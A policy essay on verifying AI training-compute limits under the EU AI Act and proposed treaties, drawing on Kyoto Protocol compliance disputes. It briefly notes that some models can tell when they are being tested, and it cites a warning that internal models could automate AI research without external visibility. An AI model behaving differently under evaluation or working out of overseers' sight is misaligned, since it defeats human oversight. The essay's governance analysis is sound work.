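In the European Union, developers must report a model once its training passes a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the EU's AI Act as of 27 July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this level has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite passing the threshold, but must prove it.

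The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the total. The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves in practice. The architecture method starts from the model. For many large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, it comes to:

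training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. Developers should estimate the total before the main run starts, and keep track of it if the estimate falls below the threshold. They may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer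 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute, because the strictest duties rest on self-declaration (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The United States dropped a similar federal requirement in 2025, when it revoked an order requiring developers to report models above a set amount of compute (Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). California and New York both adopted laws that year for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. California's law counts compute used for fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information, but they do not have to report their compute total.

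### What treaty proposals would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose far lower limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI that far surpasses humans an extinction risk. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor any permitted run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

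The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not easily evade the training ban with a small unmonitored cluster.

An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, also asks for global compute thresholds, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve.

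Governments have been less specific. Leaders including those of Canada, Germany and Kazakhstan asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they gave no compute figure (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and its AI minister said in December that governments needed to set up such a body very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The United States, whose participation would matter most, was rejecting any push for regulation in September (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

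### One training run on both sides of a limit

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP without prior approval. A developer plans to use 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, they would perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP

No run reaches full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The developer declares 35 per cent utilisation, but reviewers think 45 per cent is more likely.

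| Utilisation | Total after 30 days | When the run would pass 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (developer) | 9.1 × 10^24 | day 34, after the planned end |
| 38.6% | 1.0 × 10^25 | day 30 |
| 45% (reviewers) | 1.17 × 10^25 | day 26 |

The EU's accuracy standard would not resolve this dispute. The reviewers' total is 29 per cent above the developer's, so a declaration of 9.1 × 10^24 could be wrong by the full difference and still fall within the 30 per cent margin. That margin may be acceptable for a duty to notify, but it is too wide for a limit of 10^25, because a run declared at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could have exceeded the limit.

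The two sides might also be counting different operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Commission's guidance leaves this repeated work out of the total. If a run recalculates all of these results, the chips perform about a third more operations than the guidance counts, so chips running at 47 per cent of peak speed would have a countable utilisation of 35 per cent. The developer's declaration could then be correct even if the reviewers were right about how hard the chips were working.

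If the developer and reviewers agree on what to count, the developer's records should settle the dispute. The training log shows how many steps the run completed and how many tokens the model processed in each. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the developer's compute figure implies 15.1 trillion tokens under the architecture method, and the reviewers' figure implies 19.4 trillion. An accurate log would easily distinguish the two. Reviewers would also want records of which chips ran the job and when, the time-stamped copies of the model saved during training, and the data centre's power readings. A developer could alter one log, but making all these records agree would be harder, especially if another company owned the data centre.

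Uncertainty should therefore count against the developer until it produces the logs. The developer holds the evidence, can keep it at modest cost, and knows before starting that the run will come close to the limit. Kyoto reviewers followed a similar rule when they treated an estimate that a state could not support as a departure from the IPCC's methods. The rule is hard on an honest developer with poor records, but it could plan a smaller run. Once the developer hands over complete and consistent logs, the reviewers should have to show what is wrong with them.

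### The Kyoto disputes and their counterparts

A dispute over utilisation resembles Slovakia's dispute over its road emissions. The other kinds of dispute the branch heard also have counterparts in compute declarations, and each needs different evidence.

| Kyoto dispute | Counterpart over compute | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to keep accounts (Greece, Bulgaria) | A developer cannot reconstruct its total from its records | A visit in which staff recalculate a past run |
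| Missing registry (Canada) | A data centre has no working tool to record and report chip use | A test job with a known number of operations |
| Counting rule (Croatia) | The sides disagree about synthetic data, distillation or abandoned runs | The treaty's text |
| Contested estimate (Slovakia) | The sides disagree about utilisation | Training logs and independent records |

Record-keeping could fail as it did in Greece. A developer that rents its chips may depend on the data centre's owner for part of the evidence, and could lose access to that evidence when the contract ends. A treaty could prevent this by requiring developers to keep their own copy of the records for a fixed number of years, and every rental contract to provide for handing them over to the developer.

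Counting rules would probably cause the most trouble, because developers can often organise the same work in several ways. The Commission's guidance requires a developer to count the operations it uses to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), including text it later discards. Suppose the developer with the 9.1 × 10^24 run had first used a model with 100 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would add 2 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the limit. But the guidance exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, so if the developer published the text, its total would fall back below the limit even though its chips had done the same work.

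In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one. The guidance does not add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, which avoids double counting if the larger model's developer has already declared that compute. If that developer is outside the treaty, nobody has declared it, and the smaller model may be much more capable than one would expect from its own total.

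Abandoned runs are also difficult to count. Developers do not have to count experiments whose only contribution to the final model was what their staff learned. If a run fails after 6 × 10^24 operations and the developer starts again from scratch, it can leave out the first attempt. If it restarts from a copy saved at 4 × 10^24, those operations count because they helped produce the final model, while the 2 × 10^24 after the copy arguably do not. A treaty that limits training should also require a separate declaration for every large run, whether or not the developer keeps the result. Otherwise, a developer could train a model above the limit and avoid declaring it by calling it an experiment.

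In Croatia's case, governments had agreed on a number of tonnes without saying plainly whether it applied under the Protocol, so the ten-member enforcement branch had to decide. To avoid this, the member states of a compute treaty should settle the counting rules before the first declarations are due and update them regularly. The body that judges disputes would still face unforeseen questions, so it would need advice from lawyers as well as engineers. New rules should apply only to runs that start after the rules are adopted, so that developers can know in advance whether a planned run is lawful.

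### Deadlines and the status of a disputed run

When the enforcement branch found a state in breach, it did so 91 to 132 days after receiving the case. The training run in the example lasts only 30 days. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations, which the same 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would reach in less than three days. A body that waited for a finished declaration and sent it to reviewers before opening a case would therefore rule only after the model had been trained.

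Most of the scrutiny would therefore have to come before the training run. A developer could submit a plan stating the number of chips, duration, model size and amount of training data, and reviewers could check afterwards that the run had followed it. If a dispute arose during the run, the deadlines for logs would have to be days rather than weeks. Such short deadlines are more realistic than they would have been under Kyoto because the logs already exist, while Greece and Bulgaria had to show that new institutions worked.

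Fixed deadlines kept the Kyoto cases moving, but the enforcement branch refused to wait a few days for the first impressions of reviewers who were already in Ukraine. A compute body could be allowed to extend a deadline once, for a short fixed period, if it knew specific evidence was about to arrive.

The treaty would also have to specify what the developer may do while the dispute is pending. Under Kyoto, a state that was already eligible could keep trading until the branch ruled against it, so it benefited from delay. In the EU, by contrast, a developer's extra duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. In the example, the developer could continue the run for 25 days without crossing the limit, even on the reviewers' figure. If reviewers objected on the first day, the body would have 25 days to decide before the developer had to pause the run.

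A pause would be expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would be worth more than $300 million. This expense gives the developer a strong reason to produce its logs quickly, but it is also a reason to hold the judging body to its deadline. If the body was late through no fault of the developer, a treaty concerned with irreversible harm would still have to keep the pause in place, but it might compensate the developer.

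### Experts and cautious substitute figures

The enforcement branch habitually took advice from people who had written the review report. A body ruling on compute declarations could avoid this by hearing the engineers who had examined the logs only as witnesses, taking advice from outside engineers, and setting out each group's views separately in its decision.

Finding enough reviewers could be difficult because most people who understand large training runs work, or recently worked, for the companies that conduct them. The Kyoto rule that kept reviewers from examining their own country would need a stricter equivalent that also covered past employers, shares and consulting contracts.

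If a developer could not produce its logs, reviewers would need a substitute figure. Under the Kyoto method, they would replace only the faulty input, here the utilisation, and keep the chip count and duration if the evidence for those was good. They could take the utilisation from comparable runs. The median would be better than the average because it limits the influence of extreme values, such as Bulgaria's in the foam figures that Slovakia disputed.

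Kyoto reviewers then multiplied the result by an uncertainty factor, which could decide the outcome in a threshold case. Suppose comparable runs suggested 35 per cent, as the developer had declared. Multiplying 9.07 × 10^24 by 1.06, the Kyoto factor for moderate uncertainty, gives 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the limit. The next factor, 1.12, gives 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. The treaty would therefore have to fix the factors, and the evidence that justifies each, before any dispute began. If reviewers had already been cautious by choosing a high estimate, such as 45 per cent, they should not also apply an uncertainty factor.

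Slovakia avoided nine adjustments by explaining its figures at the hearing, long after reviewers had asked about them. A compute body should also accept late logs, because they can replace a conservative estimate with a correct total. But it should still record that the developer broke its duty to supply them on time, just as the enforcement branch still found a breach in Slovakia's national system. Otherwise, a developer could withhold its logs at little risk until it saw whether the substitute figure favoured it.

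A compute body would have an easier task than the branch in one respect. If the treaty set a limit for each run, the body would only have to decide whether the run's total was above or below it. It would need an exact total only if states or developers had compute budgets that they could use up or trade.

### Proof of repair and appeal

How a developer proves it has fixed a problem should depend on the problem. Canada's registry passed a set of functional tests, and a similar test could clear a tool that records chip use. Inspectors could run a job with a known number of operations and compare that number with the tool's report. A problem in the organisation itself, like Greece's, needs a longer check, in which reviewers return and question the staff about a new set of accounts.

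A developer may train only one or two very large models a year, so a compute body could not always wait for the next declaration. Reviewers could instead choose a past run and ask current staff to calculate its total compute from archived records. If people who had not worked on that run could reproduce the figure, that would be good evidence that the system did not depend on a few individuals.

Reviewers would also have to be available. Romania spent most of its suspension waiting after its review visit had ended. A treaty could set deadlines for the return visit and the report. If reviewers missed a deadline, the treaty could provisionally restore the developer's rights, provided there was no other reason to withhold them.

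A small independent panel should hear appeals. Such a panel could have settled Croatia's procedural complaints. It could also decide whether the first body had misread the treaty, but it could overturn technical findings only if they had no basis in the evidence. The original decision would have to stay in force during an appeal, or a developer could appeal and finish a disputed run before the panel ruled.

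The AI Act has a slower remedy. If the Commission designates a model as risky on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons. That wait may suit a model already on the market, but it would be far too slow for a training run that had stopped halfway.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Kyoto reviewers learned most when they visited a country, and AI companies have begun to admit outsiders in a somewhat similar way. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanent independent evaluators inside the major AI companies, according to Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026). The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have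 access much like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations.

These evaluators are in some ways better placed than a Kyoto review team, which usually had about a week in the country. Because they are already in the building, they could watch a training run as it happened and ask about a log the same day. That would remove much of the waiting that lengthened the Kyoto suspensions.

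In other ways they are much weaker. The companies chose the evaluators and agreed terms of access with them, whereas the UNFCCC secretariat chose the Kyoto teams from a roster and a treaty defined their task. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. No evaluator can refer a disputed figure to a body with power to act on it. The evaluators also mainly study the behaviour and risks of models, so a treaty would have to add counting compute to their work.

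The overlap between the two companies' arrangements shows how few organisations are suitable. If METR examined a run at Anthropic or OpenAI and a dispute followed, the judging body would have to find independent advisers elsewhere. Governments may help to enlarge the pool. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the leaders of six states and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to common evaluation standards and independent third-party evaluation.

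### Whether compute is the right yardstick

Carbon dioxide emissions directly cause warming, but training compute is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the difference between 35 and 45 per cent utilisation equals less than three months of progress in algorithms. A treaty body would still need to decide whether a run exceeded the limit, because an unenforced limit is useless, but it should not treat a precise compute total as a precise measure of danger.

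In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They would use another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that limits based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

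Perplexity would be easier to verify than compute in one sense, because outsiders with access to a model could run the same text through it and compare scores, much as the assessors tested Canada's registry. To check a compute total, they have to reconstruct a past training run. However, a developer can estimate compute before training but can't measure perplexity until training has produced a model. The choice of text would also matter, since a model scores better on passages it saw in training.

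Kaplan's objections are about what the score means, so better evidence about a particular model could not resolve them. Member states would have to choose which measure to use. They might reasonably use compute to decide which runs need approval and capability tests to decide what happens next. Bello points out that using capability tests this way also has problems, because some models can tell when they are being tested and companies have rewritten their own thresholds.

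### Secrets and hidden runs

The Kyoto process was largely public. States published their inventories, and the branch published the documents it relied on, so outsiders can still check Slovakia's arithmetic. Training logs are far more sensitive. They reveal how large a model is, how much data the developer used and how efficiently its software runs, which would help competitors. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

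The Kyoto cases offer only limited help with confidential data. Ukraine withheld confidential production data even though reviewers had a right to see it. In a compute dispute, reviewers could examine logs on the developer's premises and take nothing away, and the decision could state only whether the total was above the limit. This would protect secrets, but the public would have to trust the reviewers much more than it did under Kyoto.

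Hidden runs are a more serious problem, because the enforcement branch judged the accounts that states submitted and could not search for what they left out. Reviewers did find some missing emissions by comparing an inventory with energy statistics or with other countries' figures. A compute reviewer could similarly compare the capacity of a company's chips with the work it declared.

The comparison would be far too coarse to reveal a secret run. A company with 100,000 chips of the kind in the example, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. A secret run of 10^25 operations would be 0.8 per cent of that, so an error of one percentage point in the utilisation could hide it. Reviewers would need to know what the chips were doing job by job.

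Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips through supply-chain records, intelligence agencies, power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. These measures go well beyond what states accepted under Kyoto, where every visit needed their consent. Without such measures, a body modelled on the enforcement branch would mostly judge the developers that were honest enough to declare their runs. The problem is worse for models that companies use only internally. Bello cites a warning by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that companies could use such models to automate AI research "without external visibility".

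### Private developers and harm that cannot be undone

The Kyoto Protocol imposed duties on states, and most of the states in these cases compiled their own accounts, but the evidence about training compute is held by private companies. A treaty could make each state answer for the developers on its territory, but the state would then have to obtain their logs, and it might prefer to protect a successful company. Bulgaria's suspension also shows that a penalty against a state can harm companies that have done nothing wrong. A compute body might do better to restrict the developer concerned and act against the state only if it refused to cooperate.

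Location could also cause disputes. Croatia had used electricity from power stations in other Yugoslav republics, and those stations' emissions were counted elsewhere. A developer can likewise rent chips abroad or divide one run between data centres in two countries. If each state counted only the operations on its own territory, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could appear as two runs of 6 × 10^24, both below the limit. The treaty would have to assign the whole run to one declaration and let reviewers see the records in both countries.

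The largest difference is that a breach of a compute limit may be impossible to undo. Under Kyoto, a state that emitted too much could in principle make up for it later, at 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess. A developer can delete a model it should not have trained, but it cannot recover copies that it has published or that others have stolen. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that controls must stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. If a limit did separate safe models from dangerous ones, wrongly allowing a run would be far worse than wrongly delaying one, so the rules on evidence should be stricter than Kyoto's.

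The EU uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP only to decide which models deserve closer attention, and developers may exceed it. A mistaken declaration would mean a missed notification, which the developer could correct. The burden of proof and the interim rules should therefore be stricter when crossing a threshold has more serious consequences.

### A benefit worth suspending

Suspension from trading put some pressure on states that hoped to sell emission units and very little on those that did not. The international transaction log could block a suspended state's transfers automatically, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI. A compute treaty would need a benefit that its members valued and that a central body could withdraw quickly.

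Access to advanced chips is the most plausible benefit to withhold. Scher and colleagues would use export controls against states outside their agreement and offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Suspending new deliveries would hurt a developer planning to expand, but it would not stop a training run on chips the developer already had. Kyoto had a similar weakness, since a suspended state kept all its surplus emission units. Withdrawing permission to use chips in monitored data centres would be a stronger measure, but it would require inspectors or reliable technical controls on site.

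Restricting market access is another possibility, and the EU already has the power to do it. The threat would matter to a company that earned much of its revenue in Europe, but less to a government that trained models for its own use or a company that used its most capable model only internally.

Chip controls would also give a treaty body the least power over the states that control the supply. The United States and China would have to accept limits that other members could not easily impose on them, and either could leave. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol instead of making up a large shortfall. A state that believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI would have a stronger reason to leave than Canada had, and the notice period would give it time to finish a training run. A treaty could bind members for several years after they withdraw, but only other powerful states could enforce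 this.
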